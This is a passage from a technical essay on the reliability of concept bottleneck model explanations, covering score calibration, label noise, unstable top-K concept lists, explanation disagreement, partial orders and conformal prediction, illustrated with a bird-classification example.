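| orange wing patch | 5% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| forked tail | 10% | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| long bill | 30% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Small size should replace black throat in the top three. The orange wing patch contributes more to the species' total than any other concept. It is almost certainly absent, although its score of 0.60 suggests that it is present.

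A concept's weighted score is above 0.5 exactly when the concept is more likely to be present in this photo than in an average one. The list then ranks concepts by how much the photo raises their usual odds. Some readers may find that more useful than a list of common traits, but they would need to know what the scores mean.

Balanced sampling has a similar effect. If a rare concept makes up half of the training examples, the detector learns probabilities for that artificial mix. When De Santis and colleagues label images for a concept, half of the images activate the corresponding feature of their sparse autoencoder. They don't pick the images entirely at random, so the formula would only roughly describe the distortion.

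### Why standardising helps contributions but not the presence ranking

In terms of logits, the weighting adds a constant:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log r .$$

For $r = 19$, the constant is 2.94. It doesn't affect De Santis and colleagues' final layer, which takes standardised logits. Standardising subtracts the concept's average logit over the training images and divides by the standard deviation. The weighting raises both this photo's logit and the average by 2.94, so the difference between them stays the same.

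Suppose the rare concept's logits average −1.00 with a standard deviation of 1.5. In the photo where it scores 0.89, its logit is 2.09, so its standardised value is 3.09/1.5 = 2.06. Without the weighting, the logit would be −0.85 and the average −3.94, and the standardised value would still be 2.06. The final layer multiplies this value by the concept's weight for the class, so the constant that the weighting adds to the logits doesn't affect the contribution. It would affect the result in a display that multiplied the weight by the raw logit.

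A presence ranking usually shows $\sigma$ of the raw logit, which still includes the constant. Ranking by standardised logits instead would order concepts by how unusual each score is for its concept, rather than by how likely the concept is to be present. If the balanced concept's logits average zero with the same standard deviation, its score of 0.80 corresponds to a standardised logit of 0.92. The rare concept would rank first, with 2.06, even though it has only a 30% chance of being present.

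### Exclusive concepts and noisy labels

Some concepts are mutually exclusive. A bird's bill has only one shape, for example, but many bottleneck models use a separate yes-or-no detector for each possible shape. The probabilities for one bill should add up to 1, but training the detectors separately doesn't ensure that they do. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) illustrates the problem with artificial data in which four classes of very different sizes form interlocking spirals. The separate detectors predicted the largest class too often, and in some regions gave several classes scores near 1. In a bird model, the same fault could put two incompatible bill shapes in the top three concepts.

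Almudévar and colleagues compared these detectors with a model that treats the four classes as one variable, and that model showed smoother transitions between classes. Its training also penalises information unrelated to the concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate detectors. They present the results as plots, without a calibration error, so the experiment shows that the fault can occur but not how common it is in real concept models.

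Errors in the training labels are another source of distortion. If annotators flip each label with probability $\gamma$, a detector that fits those labels perfectly outputs

$$(1-\gamma)\,p + \gamma\,(1-p) = \gamma + (1-2\gamma)\,p .$$

When the label error rate $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and the same for every concept, all scores are the same increasing function of the true probability, so the ranking stays the same. Error rates that differ between concepts can change the ranking. For example, a concept with a true probability of 0.95 and 20% wrong labels scores 0.77, which puts it below a correctly labelled concept that scores 0.80.

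Real detectors don't fit noisy labels perfectly, and even uniform noise affects them unevenly. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped the labels of the 112 bird attributes at random and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by more than the average for about 23% of the concepts, which they call susceptible.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, all concepts | Susceptible concepts | Other concepts | Species accuracy |
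|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | – | – | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 66.5% | 99.0% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 39.6% | 98.6% | 4.0% |

Concepts outside the susceptible group lost almost nothing, though a group chosen for its large losses is bound to do worse than the rest. Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous, and that noise may drown out rare ones. Arithmetic supports the second explanation. If a concept is present in 5% of photos and 20% of labels are wrong, 4% of photos have a correct positive label and 19% have a false one, so about one positive label in six is right. For a concept present in half the photos, four in five are right.

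The noise also damages concepts that matter to the predictions. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest absolute weights coincided with susceptible ones. The experiment measured accuracy rather than calibration, so it doesn't show how far the noise moved the scores or how many top-K lists the noise would change.

### Scores with no natural scale

A CLIP similarity does not estimate a frequency, and its typical range can differ from phrase to phrase. Suppose that "small bird" scores between 0.24 and 0.30 across all photos and "rusty undertail" between 0.14 and 0.22. "Small bird" would then rank above "rusty undertail" even for the photo with the clearest rusty undertail. Ranking phrases by raw similarity can therefore favour those that fit almost any picture in the dataset.

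Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Stammer and colleagues note that activation strengths differ widely between concepts. To rebuild the network's activations, the autoencoder multiplies each feature's strength by a vector and adds the results. Making a feature's strength ten times larger and its vector ten times shorter would leave the sum unchanged. The rebuilt activations therefore don't determine a feature's scale. The scale depends on other training choices, such as the penalty on large strengths, so a strength of 6 for one feature need not mean more than a strength of 0.8 for another.

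### What recent papers measured

Debole and colleagues tested several concept models against human labels on four image collections: birds with 112 concepts, celebrity faces with 39, synthetic 3D shapes with 42, and skin lesions with 7. The first column gives the AUC on birds, and the others give the cumulative calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

| Model | AUC, birds | Error, birds | Error, faces | Error, shapes | Error, skin lesions |
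|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model with all human labels | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| LaBo | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| LF-CBM | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The first row shows that a high AUC does not guarantee good calibration. On the shapes, the bottleneck model has an AUC of 0.99 but a calibration error of 0.38. In a hypothetical case where every present concept scored 1 and every absent concept scored 0.44, the detector would separate the two groups perfectly, but with 14% of concept labels positive, its calibration error would be 0.86 × 0.44 = 0.38. The actual cause of the model's error may be different.

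LaBo uses text-image similarities as scores. Scoring every concept at 1 would give an error equal to one minus the share of positive labels, which is 0.80 for birds, 0.78 for faces, 0.86 for shapes and 0.88 for skin lesions. LaBo's errors are close to these values, so nearly all its scores were probably close to 1. This matters if someone reads the scores as probabilities, but LaBo's final layer can still use small differences between them.

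A low error can also be misleading. On skin lesions, LF-CBM has an error of only 0.14, but its AUC is 0.56, barely better than guessing. Because 12% of the labels are positive, scoring every concept at zero would give a lower error, about 0.12.

In VH-CBM, Debole and colleagues' own model, a *Gaussian process* estimates the probability that each concept is present, using labelled images with similar CLIP vectors. The estimate is less certain when there are no close examples. For mutually exclusive concepts such as colours, the model estimates the probabilities of all the options together. The researchers started with 40 labelled images and added labels in five rounds, each time choosing the labels with the most uncertain estimates. The final total was equivalent to 340 fully labelled images, which was 7% of the training images for birds and less than 1% for shapes.

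Better labels don't fully explain the improvement. A linear classifier trained on the same CLIP vectors with the same amount of labelling had an error of 0.23 on birds and 0.28 on faces. On the shapes, it did as well as the Gaussian process, with an error of 0.02, so the more elaborate method isn't always necessary.

These errors are all averages over concepts, so they don't show how much the reliability curves differ between concepts. The average can be the same whether all concepts share one distortion or each has its own, but the order of a list changes only if the distortions differ. A more direct test would be to recalibrate every concept and count how many top-K lists change.

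Two other papers show how much detection quality varies between concepts. De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label test images and computed the AUC for each concept. The average was 90.0% on birds, but the worst tenth of concepts averaged 79.1%. The figures were 80.6% and 67.0% for skin lesions, and 88.9% and 78.4% for ImageNet. GPT-4.1 had also produced the training labels, so any errors it made consistently wouldn't lower these results.

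In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained five bottleneck models on the bird data from different random starting points. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on photos with the concept and on photos without it, so that a detector couldn't score well just by answering "absent" for a rare concept. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.91 over the 112 concepts, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, and no concept fell below their limit of 0.6.

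They also connected each concept detector to the final layer of a different model. Species accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and it should have fallen further if the detectors' scales differed greatly between models. This suggests that full supervision gives each concept a similar scale across training runs, but it isn't evidence that different concepts share a scale.

The result depended on how strongly training enforced the concept labels. On a synthetic task with coloured shapes, the original models still reached 99.6% accuracy when the weight of the concept loss was reduced from 1 to 0.01. With swapped detectors, the same reduction lowered accuracy from 100% to 20.5%, and the detectors agreed with the true concepts only 51.6% of the time, which is close to chance.

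### Repairs and what they assume

The most direct fix is to recalibrate each concept separately, by fitting an increasing function from the concept's score to its observed frequency in labelled photos that weren't used in training. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers per concept, $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, in the function $\sigma(\alpha_j \ell_j + \beta_j)$, where $\ell_j$ is the logit. *Isotonic regression* allows any increasing curve but needs more data. The bird dataset has about 1,200 validation photos, so a concept present in 5% of them has only about 60 positive examples, and few of those may fall near the scores that matter.

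If class weighting is the only distortion, it can be corrected without extra labels. Subtracting $\log r$ from the logit recovers the true probability, provided that the detector learned the optimal output. A trained network may have other errors that this correction does not remove.

Recalibration is limited by the quality of its labels. The standard bird labels describe the species rather than the photo, so a score calibrated to them gives the probability that the bird belongs to a species that usually has the trait, even if the trait isn't visible. Recalibration also assumes that concepts stay about as common as they were in the labelled photos. If a model calibrated on garden photos is used at a seabird colony, its reliability curves may no longer apply.

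Percentile rescaling needs no concept labels. Stammer and colleagues divide each activation by a high percentile $\pi_j$ of that concept's activations in the training set, and cap the result at a maximum $M$:

$$\tilde a_j = \min\!\left(\frac{a_j}{\pi_j + \epsilon},\; M\right).$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the activation at the chosen percentile is 12 for one feature and 0.8 for another, dividing by these values turns activations of 6 and 0.8 into 0.5 and 1.0, which reverses their order. A percentile is less sensitive to outliers than the highest score in the training set, which *CHOQOLATE* maps to 1.

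The method assumes that the same percentile means the same thing for every concept. For a concept present in 40% of images, the 95th percentile score comes from a fairly clear example, but for a concept present in 2%, that score probably comes from an image that lacks the concept. If a feature is inactive in more than 95% of images, its 95th percentile is zero, and even a faint activation can reach the cap.

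Percentiles cause the same difficulty when someone corrects a concept by hand. Almudévar and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which marking a concept as present sets its logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's values, and marking it as absent sets it to the 5th. For a very rare concept, the 95th percentile may be a typical value for photos where the concept is absent.

Standardisation assumes that the average photo is a sensible reference and that one standard deviation means the same thing for every concept. Standardised scores also depend on the dataset. Adding thousands of photos of small birds would raise the average for "small size" and lower its standardised score in every photo, even though the detector is unchanged.

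Contributions are less sensitive to scale than presence scores. If one divides a concept's scores by $\pi_j$ and multiplies its weight by the same number, the contribution stays the same:

$$w_j a_j = (w_j \pi_j)\,\frac{a_j}{\pi_j}.$$

The weight already converts the concept's units into units of the class total. Scale still matters if training penalizes large weights, because a concept with small scores needs a larger weight to make the same contribution. Rescaling the scores before training can therefore change which concepts the final layer uses.

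### What calibration leaves open

A score can be perfectly calibrated even if it doesn't depend on the photo. For example, if 80% of photos show a perching shape, a detector that gives every photo a score of 0.8 for that concept is calibrated, but it can't tell which photos show the shape. If every detector worked this way, each photo would get the same list of the most common concepts. Calibration error should therefore be reported with a measure such as AUC.

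Even a calibrated and accurate presence score doesn't measure influence. After the correction for class weighting, the bird's top three concepts are perching shape, plain head and small size. This list describes the photo more accurately, but all three concepts have the same weights for the predicted species and its closest rival, so none of them helped the model choose between the two.

Calibration is also an average over photos. Suppose that black throat scores 0.8 in 100 photos and is present in 80 of them, so the score is calibrated. It might make the top three in 20 of those photos but be present in only 10 of the 20, while being present in 70 of the other 80. The score would still be calibrated overall, but the concept would be absent from half the photos where the list shows it. One can check for this by measuring calibration only on the concepts that reach the list.

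A concept detector that does well on average can still give an unreliable score for a single image. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's five detectors all did well across the dataset, but for "grey leg" in a photo of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, they gave scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Four of these scores are confident, and a user with only one of those four models could not tell that another training run had given the opposite answer.

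## Close scores and unstable lists

A detector that scores "grey leg" at 0.02 after one training run and 0.97 after another can move the concept from the bottom of a list to the top. Most variation is smaller, and whether it changes the list depends on how close the scores are where the list ends. Write $u_{(1)} \ge u_{(2)} \ge \dots$ for the ranked values, which can be presence scores or absolute contributions. The *gap at the cut* is the difference between the last concept on the list and the first one off it:

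$$g = u_{(K)} - u_{(K+1)} .$$

### How wide the gap has to be

If every value changes by less than $g/2$, the list keeps the same K concepts, because each listed concept stays above the midpoint between $u_{(K)}$ and $u_{(K+1)}$ and each omitted concept stays below it. The order of the listed concepts can still change.

For the bird photo, the third-largest contribution is white belly (0.75) and the fourth is forked tail (0.74). The same three concepts are guaranteed to stay in the top three only if every contribution changes by less than 0.005. For the top four, the limit is 0.20, because the fifth-largest contribution, black throat, is 0.34.

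This guarantee covers the worst case, in which the two concepts at the cut move towards each other. For a typical case, suppose that each value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The difference between two values then has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, and two neighbours swap with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table uses the bird's contributions and $s = 0.05$.

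| K | Last concept on the list | First concept off it | Gap | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | orange wing patch | small size | 0.10 | 8% |
| 2 | small size | white belly | 0.05 | 24% |
| 3 | white belly | forked tail | 0.01 | 44% |
| 4 | forked tail | black throat | 0.40 | under 1 in 100 million |
| 5 | black throat | long bill | 0.14 | 2% |

Forked tail can also overtake small size, which is only 0.06 ahead of it. When all four leading concepts are taken into account, the set of top three changes about half the time, rather than 44% of the time.

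The formula assumes that all contributions have the same error. If the 0.05 applies to the concept scores instead, the weights multiply it, and the error becomes 0.10 for forked tail (weight 2.0) and 0.02 for black throat (weight 0.4). The chance of a swap at K = 4 rises to about 4 in 100,000, which is still negligible. Errors may also be correlated. Poor lighting that lowers two contributions equally leaves the gap between them unchanged, while an error that raises one and lowers the other makes a swap more likely.

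### Retraining and sampling error

The 0.05 is an invented value of $s$. A real value combines errors with different causes, one of which is retraining. The five scores for "grey leg" have a standard deviation of about 0.48, though that photo is a particularly hard case.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give a retraining example that uses input features, not concepts. They generated 1,000 data points with four features, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and trained five neural networks separately to predict

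$$-8\cos(x_1 - x_2)\cos(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5\,x_3$$

plus a little noise. Exchanging $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves the formula unchanged, and $x_4$ doesn't appear in it. All five networks predicted well, with test errors between 0.47 and 0.62 for a quantity whose standard deviation was 4.91.

Laberge and colleagues then computed Shapley shares for one input at which $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same value. Four networks ranked $x_2$ first and one ranked $x_1$ first. That network had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no reason to dismiss it. A top-one list would depend on the training run, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ were the top two every time. Averaging the networks gave $x_2$ a share of 4.65 and $x_1$ 3.90, a difference with no basis in the formula.

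When a method discovers its own concepts, running it again can change the concepts as well as their scores. Hossain and colleagues compared three ways of extracting concepts from a network's activations and reported an instability score for each (lower is better). With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photos, the score was 0.28 for principal component analysis, 0.09 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.01 for K-means clustering. They chose the factorisation because K-means, though more stable, reproduced the activations less accurately (an error of 0.50 against 0.40).

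Sampling error arises when software estimates importance from a random sample. A contribution in a linear layer has none, since it is a single multiplication, but programs usually estimate Shapley shares from a sample of the possible orders. If individual samples have a standard deviation of σ, the average of $n$ samples has an error of $s = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the chance of a swap below 5% then takes

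$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{g}\right)^{2}$$

samples. With σ = 0.5, a gap of 0.40 needs 9 samples and a gap of 0.01 needs about 13,500.

More computing reduces this error, but it can be hard to tell when the ranking has settled. In an experiment on predicting income from census data, Laberge and colleagues compared each prediction with the average prediction for a sample of other people and checked whether the Shapley shares added up to the right difference. The discrepancy stopped shrinking noticeably at a sample of about 50 people, and they used 500 to be safe. But shares can add up correctly while two of them are still in the wrong order.

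### Small changes to the photo

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much a tiny change to an image alters which pixels are ranked as most important. They took 512 ImageNet photos that a network classified correctly and randomly shifted each pixel value up or down by 8 units. The predicted class stayed the same, but with all three explanation methods they tried, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes designed to disrupt the ranking had a much larger effect.

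These results concern pixels, and one reason for the low overlap probably doesn't apply to a well-chosen set of concepts. Neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable, so the top 1,000 can change a lot while the highlighted region stays in the same place. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes mostly preserved the overall shape of the map. A concept list has a similar weakness only if it contains near-synonyms.

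The researchers also applied influence functions, a method that ranks training images by their effect on a prediction, to 200 photos of roses and sunflowers. After a small, deliberate change to each photo, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the explanation methods may be working correctly. The importance scores measure the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and that sensitivity can really differ between two nearly identical photos. The linear final layer of a concept bottleneck model doesn't have this problem. Its weights are fixed, so its contributions change only if the concept scores do.

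An attacker can alter an image so that a model's concept scores change but its predicted class does not. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) introduced such attacks on bottleneck models and showed that adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, helps defend against them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes three forms of attack: erasure removes one concept, introduction strengthens a chosen concept, and confounding does both to a group of concepts.

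On the bird photo, an attacker could remove the orange wing patch from the top three by lowering its score from 0.60 to 0.49. Its contribution would fall from 0.90 to 0.735, just below that of forked tail. If the other scores stayed the same, the species would still lead its closest rival by about 1.25. The attacker couldn't get black throat into the same list, because its weight of 0.4 limits its contribution to at most 0.40. A presence list has no such limit, since any concept can reach the top if its score rises far enough. Someone with access to the image could make these changes deliberately, but ordinary noise is much less likely to push the scores in the right direction.

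Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, studied random changes instead. They used an image generator with a concept layer to add noise to the generator's input or switch chosen concepts in the generated image. They compared an ordinary classifier with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model built on the same network. For birds, with 15 concepts, the bottleneck model changed its predicted species more often than the ordinary classifier at every level of noise, but after correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant only when they switched five concepts at once. On RIVAL-10, which has ten everyday classes and 18 attributes, both models almost always kept their predictions.

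The number of concepts that changed in the image poorly explained how often the bird model changed its prediction. The distance that the model's concept score vector moved explained it better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model relying mainly on task-relevant concepts and being fairly insensitive to the rest. A stable prediction is therefore weak evidence of a stable list, particularly for a presence list, which can include concepts that the final layer hardly uses.

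Zhang and colleagues did not count changes in top-K lists, but the distance they measured sets a limit on such changes. Swapping the two concepts at the cut takes the least movement if each moves by $g/2$, which moves the vector by

$$\sqrt{(g/2)^2 + (g/2)^2} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

If the vector moves less than this limit, the set of K concepts with the highest presence scores stays the same. For the bird's top three by presence score, the gap is 0.05, so the limit is 0.035.

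### Disagreement between explanation methods

Lists can also differ because two methods define importance differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanations of input features in their work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The participants typically looked at the top five to ten features. Nearly all said that numerical values from different methods aren't directly comparable, so they compared the features' names, order and signs.

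Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures. For two explanations $A$ and $B$ with top-K lists $L_K(A)$ and $L_K(B)$, *feature agreement* is

$$\frac{|L_K(A) \cap L_K(B)|}{K} .$$

*Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that have the same position on both lists. *Sign agreement* counts only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* requires both. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which makes agreement between explanations a training objective, uses the same four measures.

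The bird's rankings by presence and by contribution have no concepts in common at K = 3. At K = 5, they share black throat, small size and white belly, so feature agreement is 0.6, but none of the three has the same place on both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Even the 0.6 means little here, because two random lists agree on $K/m$ of their concepts on average, where $m$ is the total number of concepts, and for five out of eight that is 0.625. With 112 concepts, the average would be 0.045, and an agreement of 0.6 would be substantial. Agreement figures therefore need to be reported with K and the total number of concepts.

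Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four datasets with several kinds of model, and the methods often disagreed. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

More computation wouldn't settle such conflicts. LIME and SHAP, two of the methods in the study, can both be computed correctly and still differ, just as the bird's presence and contribution lists do, because LIME reports the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted near the input and SHAP reports Shapley shares. Averaging their results would produce a number with no clear meaning. Training a model so that its explanations agree would make conflicts rarer, but two methods can also agree on a wrong answer.

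### Near-synonyms and correlated concepts

Language models write many of the phrases used as concepts, and some of those phrases mean nearly the same thing. Suppose the bird model has a second concept, "pale underside", that always has the same score as "white belly". If the final layer splits white belly's weight of 1.0 equally between the two, each contributes 0.375. The species' total is still 3.61, and the model's predictions are unchanged on every photo. But the top three are now orange wing patch, small size and forked tail. The list no longer includes the pale belly under either name, although it still contributes 0.75 in total.

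The new list also looks more reliable than the old one. The gap at the cut grows from 0.01 to 0.365, so with $s = 0.05$ the chance of a swap falls from 44% to about 1 in 8 million. Coverage stays at 61%. A wide gap means the ranked scores are far apart, but an important property may still be split among several names.

In a presence list, duplicates cause the opposite problem. If "perching shape" had a synonym that also scored 0.95, they would take the first two places and push black throat out of the top three.

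How a linear layer divides weight between duplicate concepts depends on its training. If two concepts always have the same score $a$, they add $(w_1 + w_2)\,a$ to the total, so only the sum of the weights affects the prediction. For a sum of 1.0, the weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4. A penalty on the squared weights, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, favours equal weights. A penalty on their absolute values, $|w_1| + |w_2|$, is the same for every division without a negative weight, so small details of the training procedure determine the result.

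Concepts that are merely correlated cause a milder form of the problem. Take two standardised concepts with correlation ρ and fit their weights by ordinary least squares. The variance of the difference between the two weights is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

times the variance of their sum. With ρ = 0.95 the ratio is 39. The training data determine the combined weight of the pair fairly precisely but say little about how to divide it, so retraining on slightly different photos can reorder the two while hardly affecting the predictions.

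In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) argue that linear layers make the problem worse when the true relation between concepts and classes is curved. Correlated concepts can then compensate for one another's errors, and training selects some that are unrelated to the class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, their linear model used "ratline", "horse's foot" and "feline" as evidence for a frog.

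Their alternative replaces each weight with a curve extracted from an ensemble of decision trees, under constraints that give irrelevant concepts a contribution of zero. To test it, they added irrelevant concepts made from the original scores and noise. They describe the resulting percentages both as the share of irrelevant concepts that a model selected and as the share of selected concepts that were irrelevant. On either reading, the linear layer did much worse. Across six datasets, with an average of five or ten concepts per class, its percentages ranged from 42% to 86%, compared with 0% to 33% for the curves.

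With five concepts per class, the curves also raised accuracy on ImageNet from 41.2% to 60.5% but lowered it on birds from 44.1% to 40.4%. The theoretical guarantee assumes that every combination of concept scores can occur, so it doesn't cover exact duplicates, whose scores are always equal.

A simpler fix is to add up the contributions of near-synonyms before ranking, which would put the pale belly back in third place with 0.75. Laberge and colleagues handled correlation in their house-price data by keeping only one feature from any pair whose rank correlation exceeded 0.55. Both approaches require someone to decide which concepts belong together. Correlation alone can mislead, because a black throat and an orange wing patch may occur on the same species but are different reasons for recognising it.

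### Explanations without a full ranking

Some researchers respond to close scores by measuring them. Li and colleagues divide each of the top K scores by their sum, which gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and compute the entropy

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i .$$

It is highest, at $\ln K$, when all the scores are equal. Li and colleagues treat a high value as a defect, because they want the scores to distinguish the concepts as clearly as possible.

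High entropy is a sign that the order within a list may be unreliable. It doesn't show whether the cut is stable, because the formula doesn't include the first omitted concept. For the bird, entropy is 99.7% of its maximum at K = 3 and 99.8% at K = 4, yet the cut is very unstable at K = 3 and very stable at K = 4. Equal scores aren't always a defect. If several concepts matter equally, a method that spreads their scores apart gives a less accurate explanation.

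Another response is to report close concepts as tied. Suppose two concepts count as tied when their chance of swapping is above 5%, which for $s = 0.05$ means their scores differ by less than 0.116. Orange wing patch (0.90) is then tied with small size (0.80), and small size with forked tail (0.74), but orange wing patch is not tied with forked tail. Sorting these concepts into separate groups would therefore either split a tied pair or group two concepts that are not tied.

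A *partial order* avoids this by recording only the comparisons that hold and leaving other pairs unranked. With the same margin, orange wing patch ranks above white belly and forked tail, while small size is not ranked against any of the three. Orange wing patch therefore belongs in the top three, and the other two places go to two of small size, white belly and forked tail.

Laberge and colleagues base their partial orders on disagreement between models instead of a margin. They consider every model of a given type whose error on the data is at most ε, a set called the *Rashomon set*. Each feature $i$ has a score $\phi_i$, which is its Shapley share or a similar measure, and feature $i$ ranks below feature $j$ only if $|\phi_i| \le |\phi_j|$ in all of these models. They also drop any feature whose score has different signs in different models. For some types of model, they can find the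 largest and smallest difference between two features' scores without training each model separately.

In their house-price example, they accepted models with an error up to 200 dollars above the minimum, for houses worth roughly 50,000 to 500,000 dollars. For one expensive house, overall quality ranked first in every accepted model. They left the areas of the ground floor, upper floor and garage unranked below it because the order of these three varied between models.

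The sign test had more serious consequences in a criminal justice example. Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk of reoffending, and compared two defendants, one Black and one white. In the best-fitting model, race helped explain why the Black defendant had a higher score. Other models that fit almost as well gave race the opposite sign, but all of them gave age the largest positive share. The researchers caution that their models used seven features while the real system uses 137, so the result isn't evidence of how COMPAS works.

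Laberge and colleagues drop a comparison unless every model agrees on it, even if only one in a thousand disagrees, because that model also fits the data well enough to be in the set. Unanimity also keeps the order consistent, which a majority vote may not. Suppose three models rank three features as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three models put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so a majority vote would produce a circle. Many comparisons can still survive the unanimity requirement. In the census experiment, the partial orders kept about 54% of the statements that a single known best model would have supported.

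The method covers additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not the deep networks that compute concept scores. Duplicate concepts would also have to be merged first. If some good models weight two synonyms at 1 and 0 while others weight them at 5 and −4, the method drops the second concept because its sign is inconsistent. If another good model had weights of −4 and 5, the method would drop the first concept as well.

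Bénard and colleagues replace the ranking with a *prime implicant*, a set of concepts that logically guarantees the prediction whatever scores the other concepts take. Removing any concept from the set breaks the guarantee. This is stricter than requiring the same prediction when the other scores are set to zero or to their averages. For one aerial photo of a highway, four of the seven concepts behind the highway score were enough. The model determines the size of the set, so nobody has to choose K, but there can be more than one such set. If the bird and its closest rival are the only classes, the orange wing patch alone is one prime implicant and the forked tail alone is another.

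When several explanations are valid, one can show them side by side. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024) do this for whole concept sets, so that an expert can pick the most understandable one. They sample many bottleneck models, discard the inaccurate ones, and then repeatedly select the model least similar to those already selected.

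They tested this on artificial data with six clusters of points, which seven sets of concepts could classify correctly. Among 20 proposals, the best versions of the method found six of the seven sets, while selecting proposals by clustering found only one. When an expert fixed one concept in advance, every version found both ways of completing the set. For a test on hospital records, the researchers defined five concepts from vital signs such as heart rate and temperature. The method recovered four of them and missed blood pressure.

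These alternatives are different models, so an expert who picks a concept set also picks the model that makes the predictions. Choosing the most intuitive explanation is riskier when the model is already fixed, because the choice then affects only what the user sees. An expert who expects the model to use the wing patch could select that explanation and never learn that the forked tail would have been enough.

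### Whether any tied concept will do

One could argue that close scores are harmless. If white belly contributes 0.75 and forked tail 0.74, either is a fair example of why the species scored highly, and a short list has to leave something out. We don't usually call an everyday explanation false because it mentions only one of two equally good reasons. For near-synonyms, this argument is hard to fault as long as at least one of them makes the list.

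But concepts that tie on one measure can differ on another. Forked tail, unlike white belly, would help explain why the model chose this species over the next most likely one.

Tied reasons can also differ in how useful they are. Suppose a short credit history and a high card balance count equally against a loan applicant. The applicant can pay off the balance but can't quickly lengthen the history, so the choice of which reason to list affects what the applicant can do next. If the lender chooses, it can pick the reason less likely to be challenged.

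The reply works only if people read a list as a set of examples, but they also draw conclusions from what is missing. To find out which concepts a model uses, an auditor might count how often each one appears in the lists for a thousand photos. If forked tail missed third place by 0.01 in every photo, it would never appear in a top-three list, and the auditor would conclude that the model doesn't use it. Choosing at random between tied concepts would correct the count, but the same photo could then produce a different list each time someone opened it.

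## Methods that attach uncertainty to the list

A top-three list looks the same whether the third and fourth concepts' scores differ by 0.01 or 0.40. Several methods add a probability or a limit on errors, but these can refer to different claims: that a concept is present in the photo, that it matters to the model's predictions, or that its rank is correct. A guarantee about one claim does not apply to the others.

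### How conformal prediction works

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It works with any model, however inaccurate, and needs only a calibration set of labelled examples that the model didn't see in training.

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits, and its user accepts an error rate of ε = 0.1. For each of 99 calibration images, the user computes a *non-conformity score*, which is high when the network does badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the network's probability for the true digit. The threshold $Q$ is the 90th smallest of these scores. If $Q$ is 0.8, the set for a new image contains every digit with a probability of at least 0.2. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "4" and 0.25 to "9", the set contains both digits.

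With $n$ calibration examples, $Q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$-th smallest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is no higher than $Q$ with probability 90%. This guarantee requires only that the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. With fewer than nine calibration images, no finite threshold would give 90%, and the set would have to include every digit.

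### Conformal sets of concepts

Qian and colleagues apply this method to concept bottleneck models. They hold out 10% of the data for calibration and sort each image's concept scores, which lie between 0 and 1. They write the non-conformity score in two ways and treat them as equal. The first is

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl(1-a_{(j)}\bigr) + \lambda\sum_{j=K+1}^{m} a_{(j)},$$

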